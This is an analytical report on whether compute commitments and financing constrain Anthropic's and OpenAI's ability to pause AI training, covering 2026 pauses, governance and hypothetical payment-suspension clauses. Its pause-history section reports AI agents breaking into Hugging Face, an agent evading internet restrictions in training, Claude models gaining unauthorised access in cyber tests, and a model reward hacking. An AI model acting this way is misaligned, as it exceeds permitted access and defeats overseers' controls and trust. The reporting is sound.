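These are rough figures. Anthropic's revenue, operating profit and computing costs for the second quarter imply that it spent about $5 billion on everything other than computing, or $1.7 billion a month. If all that spending continued, the 22 months would shrink to 17 and the 40 months to 31. But some of it, such as the fees Anthropic pays to partners that resell its models, would stop.

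The calculation also leaves out Anthropic's unused credit lines of about $15 billion, its right to leave the SpaceX contract, and any freedom to postpone purchases from Amazon and Google. All of these would help the company last longer.

Suppliers have offered more money, but Anthropic may not be able to borrow it during a pause. Amazon will lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in $5 billion instalments. Mint reports that the instalments depend on Anthropic meeting capacity milestones, while Cape Fear Advisors, citing Amazon's quarterly report, says they depend on Amazon delivering the computing. Either way, Anthropic might have to wait for the money if it asked Amazon to postpone deliveries. The loan facility expires in May 2029, 30 months after the listing.

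### A training pause with sales continuing

Few faults would force Anthropic to withdraw all its models at once. In an alternative scenario, it stops training but keeps selling, its revenue stays at the third-quarter level, and its non-computing costs stay at the second-quarter level.

Revenue of $5.7 billion a month would then cover almost all of the computing bill until September 2027. Including its other costs, Anthropic would lose about $1.9 billion a month until then and $5.8 billion a month afterwards. Its $237 billion would last about four years. If rivals' newer models immediately took half its sales, the money would last a little under three years.

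Anthropic might do better than this by using the idle chips to serve customers, as in the earlier example of a training pause. In the third quarter it ran short of capacity for customers and bought $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links that purchase to the quarter's operating loss, which followed a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. If Anthropic had paused training that summer and used the chips to serve customers, it might have avoided much of the $5 billion expense.

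That is a strong argument against the view that fixed commitments prevent a developer from stopping. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also points out that Anthropic has used little of its investors' money. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion. But most of the commitments fall due later, so the small amount spent so far is a poor guide to what Anthropic will need in 2029.

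Investors would probably lose patience with a long pause well before Anthropic ran out of cash. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or 16 times its annualised revenue, so buyers at that price are counting on a lot of growth. A long pause could make it expensive to sell more shares or borrow, and Anthropic's bonds are already rated BB+, one notch below investment grade.

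### The SpaceX contract

SpaceX rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic and also owns the business that makes Grok, a competing AI model. Their first agreement, in May 2026, was for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The $3.75 billion exit cost given earlier was based on those terms.

The contract has since become much larger. Its maximum cost was $84.5 billion by late September and $120.5 billion by the October filing. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, probably in December 2026. Either side can still leave on 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

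At the full rate, 90 days of rent cost about $9.3 billion. Giving up the chips during the initial periods would cost more. If Anthropic decided at the start of December 2026 to give up all the chips, and could give notice only when each period ended, it might pay rent on some of them until the end of June 2027. The total would be somewhat less than $22 billion, because rent on some chips would end earlier.

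In the pause formula, the rent under this contract is part of F, the fixed payment, until the notice period ends. After that it counts towards v, the costs that Anthropic avoids by stopping. A halt that continued for a year after the notice period would save about $37 billion. Anthropic would still owe money under its other big contracts during a halt.

The contract is therefore useful in a long halt but not in a short one, because a two-month repair would be finished before the notice period ended. Anthropic would also have no right to the chips afterwards, and SpaceX could use them to train Grok or rent them to another developer. To resume training, Anthropic might have to buy short-term capacity at the prices that hurt its third-quarter results.

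SpaceX could also use the notice clause to take back the chips and strengthen its own models, or threaten to do so when the companies renegotiate the price. Losing the chips would force Anthropic to choose between training and serving customers, at a time set by SpaceX.

Contracts that neither side can cancel protect a developer from this. Neither party to the Broadcom leases can leave unless the other defaults, so Anthropic could pause for a year and still have its TPUs. But Anthropic also could not return the chips to make a pause cheaper. To have that option and still keep the supplier bound, it would need a contract that only it could leave, and a supplier would presumably charge for that.

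Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also supply Anthropic, all sell competing models, and Anthropic warns that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

The prospectus spends 93 pages on risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic's models now contribute to the company's own research, and that the prospectus warns AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu said the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

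Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warnings therefore show that Anthropic has considered these dangers, but not how much money it would give up to avoid them.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a general slowdown by Anthropic alone. He thinks the company plays down both the dangers and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his view, its main business plan is recursive self-improvement, using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company that believes this has a reason to keep training even if its compute is free.

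Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a firmer commitment in a message on the day of the listing. He promised to pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and not to give in to business or political pressure. He added that the company's stronger finances strengthened its resolve, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

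The two positions may be compatible, since Anthropic could hold back a model it considered unsafe while refusing to slow its research overall unless its competitors did too. Amodei's point about money is partly right, because the listing added 11 to 18 months to the reserves in the table above. It also removed one source of pressure against pausing, the risk of disrupting Anthropic's first sale of shares.

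### Who could order a pause

Public shareholders have little power to make Anthropic pause or to stop it from pausing. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special classes of shares whose holders control most decisions.

- The seven co-founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, including the election of some directors.
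- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested", elects a majority of the board. The Tech Portal gives this as four of the seven directors.

Neither the founders' special share nor the trust's carries any right to profits. The suppliers that have invested in Anthropic mostly hold shares without votes, and Amazon has no seat on the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against those of other people its conduct affects. They could therefore defend an expensive pause in court more easily than an ordinary company's directors, but this doesn't reduce what Anthropic owes its suppliers.

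Four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide an ordinary matter, and each founder can sell or give away up to 98% of their shares and keep their vote, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). A founder who had done so would lose much less money from a pause than other shareholders would. All seven have made non-binding pledges to eventually give away 80% of their shares.

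The trust could replace a majority of the directors if they refused to stop, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He considers the trust a good governance body rather than one built around AI safety. If he is right, the trust could support a pause that the founders wanted but would struggle to impose one that the founders and employees opposed.

Employees have their own money at stake in a decision to pause. The shares closed their first day just above $97, 17% over the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from that day, but most existing shareholders have to keep at least some of their shares for up to 180 days. A pause before the middle of May 2027 could therefore reduce the value of shares that employees couldn't yet sell.

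## The training pauses and the cancelled release of 2026

Heavy spending commitments did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from pausing some of their work in 2026. Both had promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute. OpenAI twice stopped some training of its most capable models and shelved a finished one. Anthropic halted some training and testing in the summer, and in November it put off training its next large model.

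Pretraining, the first stage of training, gives a model its general abilities using an enormous body of text and other data. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards it for succeeding. RL tasks often let the model run code or use other software, so a model can do real damage during this stage.

| Stoppage | What stopped | What continued | Length |
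| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, summer | RL on its latest models meant for release | Product work, smaller-scale training | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, largest RL run | One very large run | Smaller runs | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Sales, apparently | 11 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Sales of older models | Never released |
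| Anthropic, cyber tests | Outside tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Sales | Over by 31 August |
| Anthropic, RL | Higher-risk training environments | Sales | Several weeks, longer for some |
| Anthropic, pretraining | Its next large model | Sales, smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, from November |

Neither company has published a dollar figure for any of these.

### OpenAI's summer halt

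In July OpenAI found that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release.

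OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer because it wanted evidence from smaller runs first. By then it was also cautious because Astra, its next model, seemed able to carry out serious cyberattacks without help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the large run restarted on 28 August, while some small experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September. The post doesn't give the date the large run stopped. If it was 21 July, when OpenAI announced its part in the break-in, the hold lasted 38 days.

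Customers noticed little of this. Fortune (2026) reported in August that work on customer-facing products was continuing. OpenAI delayed Astra's release, but it hadn't announced a date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was. The model came out on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's sales then surged, so the company probably received much of the delayed revenue later instead of losing it.

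The August post says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that OpenAI had used $4 million to $15 million of compute just to investigate the break-in.

OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At $4.00 per GPU-hour, the long-contract price in the SemiAnalysis illustration, leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for two weeks would cost roughly $134 million, or about 9% of what OpenAI earned in an average two weeks that quarter. OpenAI would have owed the rent in any case, but the true cost of idle chips could be lower if it used them for other work, or higher if other clusters stood idle too.

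OpenAI will probably lose more computing time to the safeguards it added during the two-week halt than to the halt itself. It estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. With a fixed number of chips, the monitoring takes up a sixth of their capacity, or about two months of computing a year. A developer would lose slightly less to four two-week halts a year.

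### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

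OpenAI restarted RL and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The reference to internal use suggests that customers kept access throughout. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks later (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Outsiders therefore had little chance to judge whether the pause was long enough.

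The cancelled release is stronger evidence, because the model was finished and OpenAI could have sold it. OpenAI halted the October rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work and GPT-6.2 Sol*). Customers therefore waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1.

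Suppose 6.1 would have added 10% to annualised revenue of $50 billion. Seven weeks without it would have cost OpenAI about $670 million in sales. Microsoft would have received about $135 million of that at its reported 20% share, though OpenAI may only have postponed that payment if it later reaches the cap. OpenAI may also have wasted some of the money it spent training 6.1, but it hasn't said how much of that work it reused in 6.2.

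OpenAI missed its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter, when it had planned to release 6.1, so the decision to shelve the model looks expensive in hindsight. But OpenAI made that decision in September, just after GPT-6 had lifted sales, and may have expected to afford the delay easily. It is less clear whether OpenAI would shelve a model after two bad quarters.

### Anthropic's halts in spring and summer

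In summer 2026, Anthropic paused some testing and training after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during several cyber tests. The company says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused the higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks.

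By 31 August the outside tests were running again under stricter rules. Most RL had also resumed, though some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or better monitoring software. Nolan (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to disclose a pause of this kind, after OpenAI.

A pause in testing alone slows a developer only if the developer needs the results before releasing a model. The halt to RL is more relevant, but Anthropic doesn't say how much of its training took place in the environments it paused. The post gives no figure for any money or compute lost.

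It does describe earlier stoppages that had received less attention. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model had started finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for repair.

Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Mowshowitz reports that it had about 5,300 employees by September, so the engineers moved were equal to a little under 3% of that number. Anthropic was negotiating large compute deals in the same months, including those with SpaceX and Broadcom. Taking on more commitments therefore didn't stop it from moving staff to this work, although the move cost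 it far less than a pause in sales would have.

### Anthropic's delay after its share listing

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. He wrote that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The announcement appears in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

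Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that holding models back, both inside the company and from customers, had led to "costly delays". He did not say how much the delays had cost. Anthropic's existing models remained on sale.

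This delay is better evidence of willingness to stop than the summer halts, since Anthropic wasn't responding to an embarrassing incident. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow down only alongside the rest of the industry. The delay qualifies that reading, because Anthropic slowed down alone, although only by weeks.

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in the month it listed its shares, and it announced the delay 11 days after they began trading. It may have waited until it had investors' money before giving them news that could lower the share price. It may also have needed the time to plan the delay. No published evidence shows why it announced the delay when it did.

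The share price doesn't settle the question either. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the shares had already fallen below the offer price in the week before the announcement. That fall at least didn't stop Anthropic from announcing the delay.

### OpenAI's biggest bills come later

OpenAI made its decisions in 2026 before most of its compute bills were due. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, a US software and cloud company, over about five years from 2027. If the spending is spread evenly, it comes to $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion in late November 2026.

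If OpenAI pays most of its roughly $750 billion of compute commitments between 2027 and 2030, its bills will average nearly $190 billion a year. The $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September would cover about eight months at that rate. OpenAI plans to pay the rest from higher sales and new investment, and a long stoppage would endanger both.

OpenAI's finance chief has reportedly worried about how the company would pay for compute if revenue grew too slowly. This suggests that the company's compute commitments seem heavy to insiders as well as outsiders, but there is no sign that she argued against a pause.

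A two-week halt to RL would hardly change this, even in 2029, because OpenAI would still sell its existing models. If it withdrew all its models for six months that year, it would owe roughly $95 billion at the average rate while earning almost nothing. OpenAI could survive that only with a very large reserve, new investors, or suppliers willing to wait for payment.

Neither company did anything close to this in 2026. The completed training pauses lasted weeks, and customers could still buy the existing models. Anthropic's revenue was also growing fast, and it earned more in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. These decisions show that a developer with large commitments can still pause, but they are weak evidence about whether one with falling sales would withdraw its main product for months.

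The known pauses are also a biased sample, since a developer that considered pausing and decided against it because of its bills would have little reason to announce this. A company that set its new security requirements with the cost in mind might also end a pause early for financial reasons and truthfully report that it had met them.

### Whether financing shortened or prevented a pause

None of the three company posts about the summer halts mentions lenders, leases or payments to suppliers. OpenAI says it restarted its large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Anthropic attributes the remaining restrictions to the need for manual reviews and an updated monitoring tool. I found no public statement by an executive, employee or lender that financing had hastened, shortened or prevented any of these halts.

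Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, so that each model can't immediately speed up work on its successor. Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. UNN says the shorter period reflects pressure on AI companies to balance safety with investors' demands for fast releases.

UNN quotes no investor making such a demand, and Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Competition could also explain the shorter period. If Anthropic waited 90 days while its rivals used their new models immediately, it might fall behind even if its investors were patient.

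The lack of any direct statement is only weak evidence that financing didn't matter. A company has good reasons not to say publicly that it can't afford to stop. Lenders might charge more, customers might leave, and governments might conclude that the company shouldn't make safety decisions by itself.

### Competition as a rival explanation

Anthropic has been much more open about competition. It used to promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

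Anthropic signed most of its large compute contracts after February, so they are less likely to have caused this change. But it may already have been planning them, and a promise to stop training could have worried the suppliers and investors it was negotiating with.

Dropping the promise didn't stop Anthropic from pausing later that year, but it left the company free to restart whenever it liked. The old promise would have put more pressure on Anthropic to stay paused when that became expensive.

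In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that the industry should slow its work together so that safety measures could catch up. The November announcement came in a sequel, which rejects stopping AI development altogether because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

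Amodei therefore wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability without corresponding improvements in safety. He also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He doesn't think every company will comply with voluntary measures. Hours after the essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, UA.News reports.

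Amodei measures the harm from the six-week delay in time lost relative to rivals. He says leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Unless its rivals also slowed down, a developer with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in six weeks, even if it owed nothing for its chips.

In principle, two changes would separate competitive pressure from financial pressure. If all developers had to pause together, they would no longer fear losing ground to each other, but they would still owe rent on their compute. A supplier could instead suspend one developer's rent, which would let that developer wait longer while its rivals kept improving their models. In its August post, Anthropic asks for the first change, a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together, but not for relief from compute contracts.

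That suggests competition was a stronger pressure in 2026 than the risk of missing a payment, at least for Anthropic. It had plenty of cash, and it was so short of computing for its customers that it could have used idle training chips to serve them.

The balance could change as the bills grow, because a developer that loses customers to rivals also has less money for rent.

Anthropic's next decision may offer slightly better evidence. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. An extension would show that Anthropic is willing to lose more ground to competitors. The extension would still be a weak test of financial pressure, because Anthropic has enough money to pay for its chips for many more months.

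## Contract terms that suspend payments during a stoppage

A developer could stay paused for longer if it could suspend its rent payments during the pause. Some borrowers already have a similar right. In August 2024, Grenada became the first country to use a "hurricane clause" to postpone payments on a government bond, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2024).

### How Grenada's clause works

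Grenada defaulted in 2013, and in 2015 it exchanged its old bonds for new ones with half the principal, a 7% interest rate and a 2030 maturity. The government wanted the right to postpone payments after another bad storm, because Hurricane Ivan in 2004 had done damage worth about twice the country's annual output.

The clause relies on Grenada's storm insurance, which comes from a regional fund called CCRIF. After a storm, the fund estimates the damage with a model agreed in advance. If the fund pays out, Grenada may skip its next half-yearly bond payment when the modelled loss is more than $15 million, or two payments when it is more than $30 million. Grenada can use the clause up to three times.

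Hurricane Beryl struck on 1 July 2024, and CCRIF had paid Grenada $44 million by mid-July. Grenada postponed the bond payments due in November 2024 and May 2025, according to the official notice to bondholders reprinted in The New Today's *Deferral of payment due to Beryl*. The skipped interest becomes principal on the day it would have been due, so it earns interest too. Grenada repays the postponed amount in equal instalments over the rest of the bond's life. Postponing these payments isn't a default, so bondholders can't demand the whole debt at once.

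Reports differ on how much in debt payments Grenada postponed. Insurance Journal gives just over $12.5 million on the bond and roughly $5 million on a Taiwanese loan and two smaller loans. Climate Home News' *In a world first, Grenada activates debt pause after Hurricane Beryl destruction* gives about $30 million.

The lower figure fits the government's accounts better. In the last quarter of 2024, which included one of the two skipped dates, Grenada's ordinary payments to foreign creditors were about $9.7 million below budget, according to figures from its Ministry of Finance. Doubling that to cover both dates gives about $19 million. This is only a rough check, because Grenada had also paid less than it budgeted a year earlier.

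Either way, the clause provided less money than the insurance. Grenada also drew a $20 million disaster loan arranged in advance with the World Bank. The ministry's *Debt Report 2024* says that savings and insurance paid for most of the recovery. The IMF's *Grenada* (2025), a staff statement, describes the country's disaster financing as "proven effective", but it doesn't assess the clause separately.

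### What the bondholders received

The 2015 deal gave bondholders a share of the revenue from Grenada's citizenship programme, which grants passports to foreigners who invest or donate. They receive a payment only for years when the programme brings in more than $15 million, and the total is capped.

A 2015 release from Grenada's Ministry of Finance shows that the parties had agreed on this revenue share while they were still considering the hurricane clause, so the share wasn't simply payment for the clause. The bondholders were also about to lose half their principal. The terms they accepted are therefore a poor guide to what lenders would ask of a healthy company.

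Bondholders also got some protection against misuse. Grenada can't use the clause if it has cut its storm insurance, unless CCRIF made the cut and refused to reverse it. Grenada also has to report on its recovery.

Revenue-share payments continued after the storm. In the quarter when Grenada skipped its first bond payment, it recorded the equivalent of $29 million in "interest payments" from the citizenship programme. These were apparently the bondholders' share, and they exceeded Reuters' figure for all the payments Grenada postponed.

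### What compute contracts provide now

Most compute contracts are private, but commercial contracts commonly include a few terms that could apply to a stoppage.

A force majeure clause excuses a party from its duties when an event outside its control, such as a war or an earthquake, prevents it from performing them. What the clause covers depends on its wording, but higher costs usually aren't a valid excuse, and many clauses still require a party to pay money it owes.

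A change-of-law clause sets out who bears the cost if a new law affects the contract. It may let the parties adjust the price, renegotiate or end the contract. Suppliers often ask for one so they can pass on the cost of new rules.

Termination rights let a party end the contract, for example after a serious breach or a long force majeure event. Anthropic has an unusually generous right to leave its SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice, but it would give up the chips if it left.

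A pause that a developer chooses would probably not count as force majeure. The developer controls the decision, and nothing prevents it from paying. A government order to stop training is outside the developer's control, but doesn't make it illegal to pay rent or use the chips for something else. The supplier might also argue that the developer's carelessness led to the order.

| Reason for the stoppage | Would the rent stop under ordinary terms? |
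| --- | --- |
| The developer finds a fault and stops | Probably not |
| A regulator asks it to stop, and it agrees | Probably not |
| A government forbids it to train or sell the model | Possibly, if the clause covers payments and the chips have no other permitted use |
| A government closes the data centre | Probably, because the supplier can't provide the capacity |

These are inferences from general contract practice, and the wording of a particular contract could reverse any of them.

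A developer could negotiate better terms, but it would need to do so before signing. Clifford Chance warns that changing a contract later to satisfy lenders is much harder. The firm also describes loans that track a contract's performance in real time, with triggers that let the lender stop funding or demand early repayment. Suspending rent could set off these triggers even if the compute contract allowed it, so the supplier's loan would have to allow it too.

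### A hypothetical safety-suspension clause

The clause below is an invented example that borrows its structure from Grenada's bond.

| Term | Grenada's bond | Compute lease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A storm with a modelled loss above $15 million | A serious safety fault of a kind listed in the contract, or a government order |
| Who confirms it | CCRIF | An outside evaluator named at signing, or a regulator |
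| Longest suspension | Two half-yearly payments | Six months |
| Number of uses | Three | Two |
| Postponed payments | Spread over the remaining term, with interest | Added to the end of the lease, with interest |
| Protection for the creditor | Grenada keeps its insurance and reports on its recovery | The developer hands back the chips, and the supplier can rent them to others |

The trigger for suspending payments would be the hardest part to agree on. Climate Home News reports that Grenada and its creditors had trouble choosing between options such as wind speed and economic losses. They had decades of storm records to work from, while the parties to a compute contract would have no comparable record of stoppages.

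A narrow trigger, such as a model breaking into outside computers, would be fairly easy to confirm. It would have covered OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in, but not Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training, which no incident had caused. Precautionary pauses may be the more valuable kind, because they can come before any harm.

A broader trigger could let the evaluator decide whether a model is too dangerous to use. That would cover more pauses, but a developer deciding within days whether to withdraw a model couldn't be sure of getting relief. Grenada's agreement with the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, leaves similar uncertainty because the creditors only "undertook to consider" the effects of severe weather on the country's debts.

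### The cost of a six-month deferral

Suppose a developer has a five-year lease at $1 billion a month. After two years it suspends the rent for six months, and the unpaid rent accrues interest at 8% a year. By the end of the suspension it owes $6.1 billion in deferred rent and interest. The total it eventually pays depends on the repayment schedule.

| Repayment | Payments | Total repaid | Interest |
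| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added to the end of the lease | $1.27 billion a month for six months | $7.62 billion | $1.62 billion |
| Spread over the remaining 30 months, as in Grenada | $225 million a month on top of the rent | $6.75 billion | $0.75 billion |

Adding the suspended payments to the end of the contract costs more because the developer borrows for longer. But it keeps the bills at their old level just after the pause, when customers may be slow to return.

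With either schedule the developer has only borrowed the rent, so a month without sales in the original example would still cost it 80.

The developer's cash would last longer, though. In that example, a leaseholder with a reserve of 180 and salaries of 15 a month could stop for four months. If it could postpone its monthly rent of 30 for the first six months, it could stop for eight. It would then have no cash and owe 180 plus interest, so it might be tempted into a risky release. Emily Wilkinson of the think tank ODI made a similar objection to clauses like Grenada's, telling Climate Home News that delaying repayments "only kicks the can down the road" and that creditors should forgive some of the debt.

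Renting out the idle chips would reduce the cost itself. If the supplier rented them out for $600 million a month and credited that to the developer, the developer would postpone only $400 million a month. Its final bill would fall from $7.6 billion to about $3 billion.

In a tight market, a paused developer might have no payments to postpone, because the supplier could rent the capacity to others. In Nishball and colleagues' illustration, short rentals are priced at $6.75 an hour and long contracts at about $4.00, which suggests that a supplier could have earned more in 2026 from temporary tenants than from the paused developer. However, those tenants might include rivals training their own models.

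### How much more the supplier might charge

A supplier that agrees to this clause has promised to lend about $6 billion whenever the evaluator confirms a fault. By then the developer would be a riskier borrower, so 8% interest might be too low. If lenders would otherwise charge 12%, the postponed payments would be worth about $670 million less than the rent they replaced.

If the developer had a one-in-five chance of using the clause during the lease, the supplier's expected loss would be about $135 million. A fee of 0.5% a year on $6 billion would roughly cover that loss, raising $150 million over five years, or only 0.25% of the $60 billion in rent. But nobody has good data on how often developers will need long pauses, and a nervous lender might charge several times as much or refuse.

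### Revenue shares, reserves and insurance

A revenue share could have a similar effect without an evaluator. Suppose the financier normally receives $1 billion a month from its share, and the contract extends the term by the length of any halt in sales. If sales stop for six months, the developer pays nothing during the halt and pays the share for six extra months after the original term ends.

If sales return to their old level, those months cost $6 billion, with no interest. If sales have grown by 27%, the months cost about as much as the deferred rent, and if sales have doubled, they cost $12 billion. The extension therefore costs a developer little if its business never recovers and a lot if it grows quickly. If the developer paused training but sales continued, it would keep paying its share and would have the revenue to do so.

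A developer could also save $6 billion in advance. If it raises money at 8% a year and earns 4% on the reserve, holding the reserve costs $240 million a year, or $1.2 billion over five years. During a stoppage, it could then keep paying rent without asking anyone to confirm the danger. To avoid the temptation to spend the reserve on more chips, it could keep the money in a restricted account that can be used only for rent during a safety stoppage.

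The size of the reserve could vary. Simon Connor, a partner at Clifford Chance, expects lenders to use reserves that grow when a compute service performs badly and shrink when it performs well. A pause reserve could grow when outside tests found more problems with a model, although the developer would then have a reason to avoid strict testers.

Insurance could pay the rent outright during a stoppage, whereas the liability insurance discussed earlier compensates victims. This would lower the cost of stopping, because the developer would receive the money only if it stopped. Grenada's insurance for 2025–26 cost about $1.8 million before fees, according to its Ministry of Finance. At that price, the 2024 payout equaled about 24 years of premiums.

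The World Bank's *Case Study Jamaica 2026 Cat Bond* describes a bond that covers $200 million of storm risk for four years. Its investors receive 6.75% a year for bearing an expected loss of 2.48%, or about 2.7 times that loss. An AI developer would probably pay much more relative to the cover. At the same multiple, covering $6 billion of rent against a 4% annual chance of a six-month stoppage would cost about $650 million a year, or about 11% of the cover.

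The table compares the four arrangements for a developer that loses all its sales for six months.

| Arrangement | Cost over five years without a pause | Left to pay after a six-month pause | Needs outside confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deferred rent | $0.15 billion in fees | $7.6 billion, less any rent from other tenants | Yes |
| Revenue share with a longer term | None beyond the usual share | $6 billion if sales recover fully | No |
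| Reserve | $1.2 billion | Nothing, but the reserve is empty | No |
| Insurance | $3.3 billion in premiums | Nothing | Yes |

A developer could combine savings with a right to defer payments, as Grenada did. For example, the developer might save enough to cover the first two months' rent and defer rent only if the stoppage lasted longer. This would also avoid disputes, in most short pauses, over whether the right to defer had been triggered.

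### False claims of danger

A developer that was short of cash could exaggerate a fault in its model to suspend its payments, whereas Grenada can't cause a hurricane to suspend its own. The temptation depends on how much the developer would lose by withdrawing the model. In the original example, a healthy developer wouldn't withdraw its only model for this purpose, because it would lose 80 a month to postpone rent of 30 that it would still owe.

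A false alarm about training would be much more attractive, because a developer that stopped training and used the chips to serve customers would gain 16 a month at first. With a suspension, it could also postpone its rent. The contract should therefore suspend rent only on chips the developer hands back.

That rule wouldn't deter a developer whose sales had already collapsed, since the developer would have little to lose by stopping. The evaluator's honesty would matter most in that case. CCRIF has a good reason not to exaggerate storm damage, because it pays Grenada when it confirms a large loss. An evaluator chosen and paid by the developer has no such reason, and might approve a doubtful claim to get more work.

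The contract could copy this part of Grenada's arrangement more closely. The developer would buy a modest insurance policy against safety faults and would stop paying rent only if the insurer paid a claim. Because the insurer would lose money on every claim it paid, it would have a reason to reject genuine claims as well as false alarms, so the developer would need a quick way to appeal.

### Suppliers with debts of their own

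Grenada's bondholders included the investment firms Franklin Templeton and T. Rowe Price, which could wait for their money. An AI cloud or SPV usually can't wait for its rent, because it uses that money to repay its own lenders.

Suppose a supplier receives $1 billion a month in rent, spends $100 million on running costs and owes lenders $690 million. Its income after running costs is 1.3 times its debt payments, which is the coverage ratio banks ask for. If the rent stops and its costs stay the same, it needs $790 million a month from other sources, or about $4.7 billion over six months. Temporary tenants paying $600 million a month would reduce the six-month gap to about $1.1 billion.

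If the clause covered only the developer's lease, the developer could bankrupt its supplier even while following the contract exactly. To prevent this, the supplier's lenders could agree to postpone the supplier's loan payments for the same six months, or a guarantor such as Broadcom or Nvidia could lend the supplier enough to cover the shortfall and avoid a costlier default.

### Many developers pausing at once

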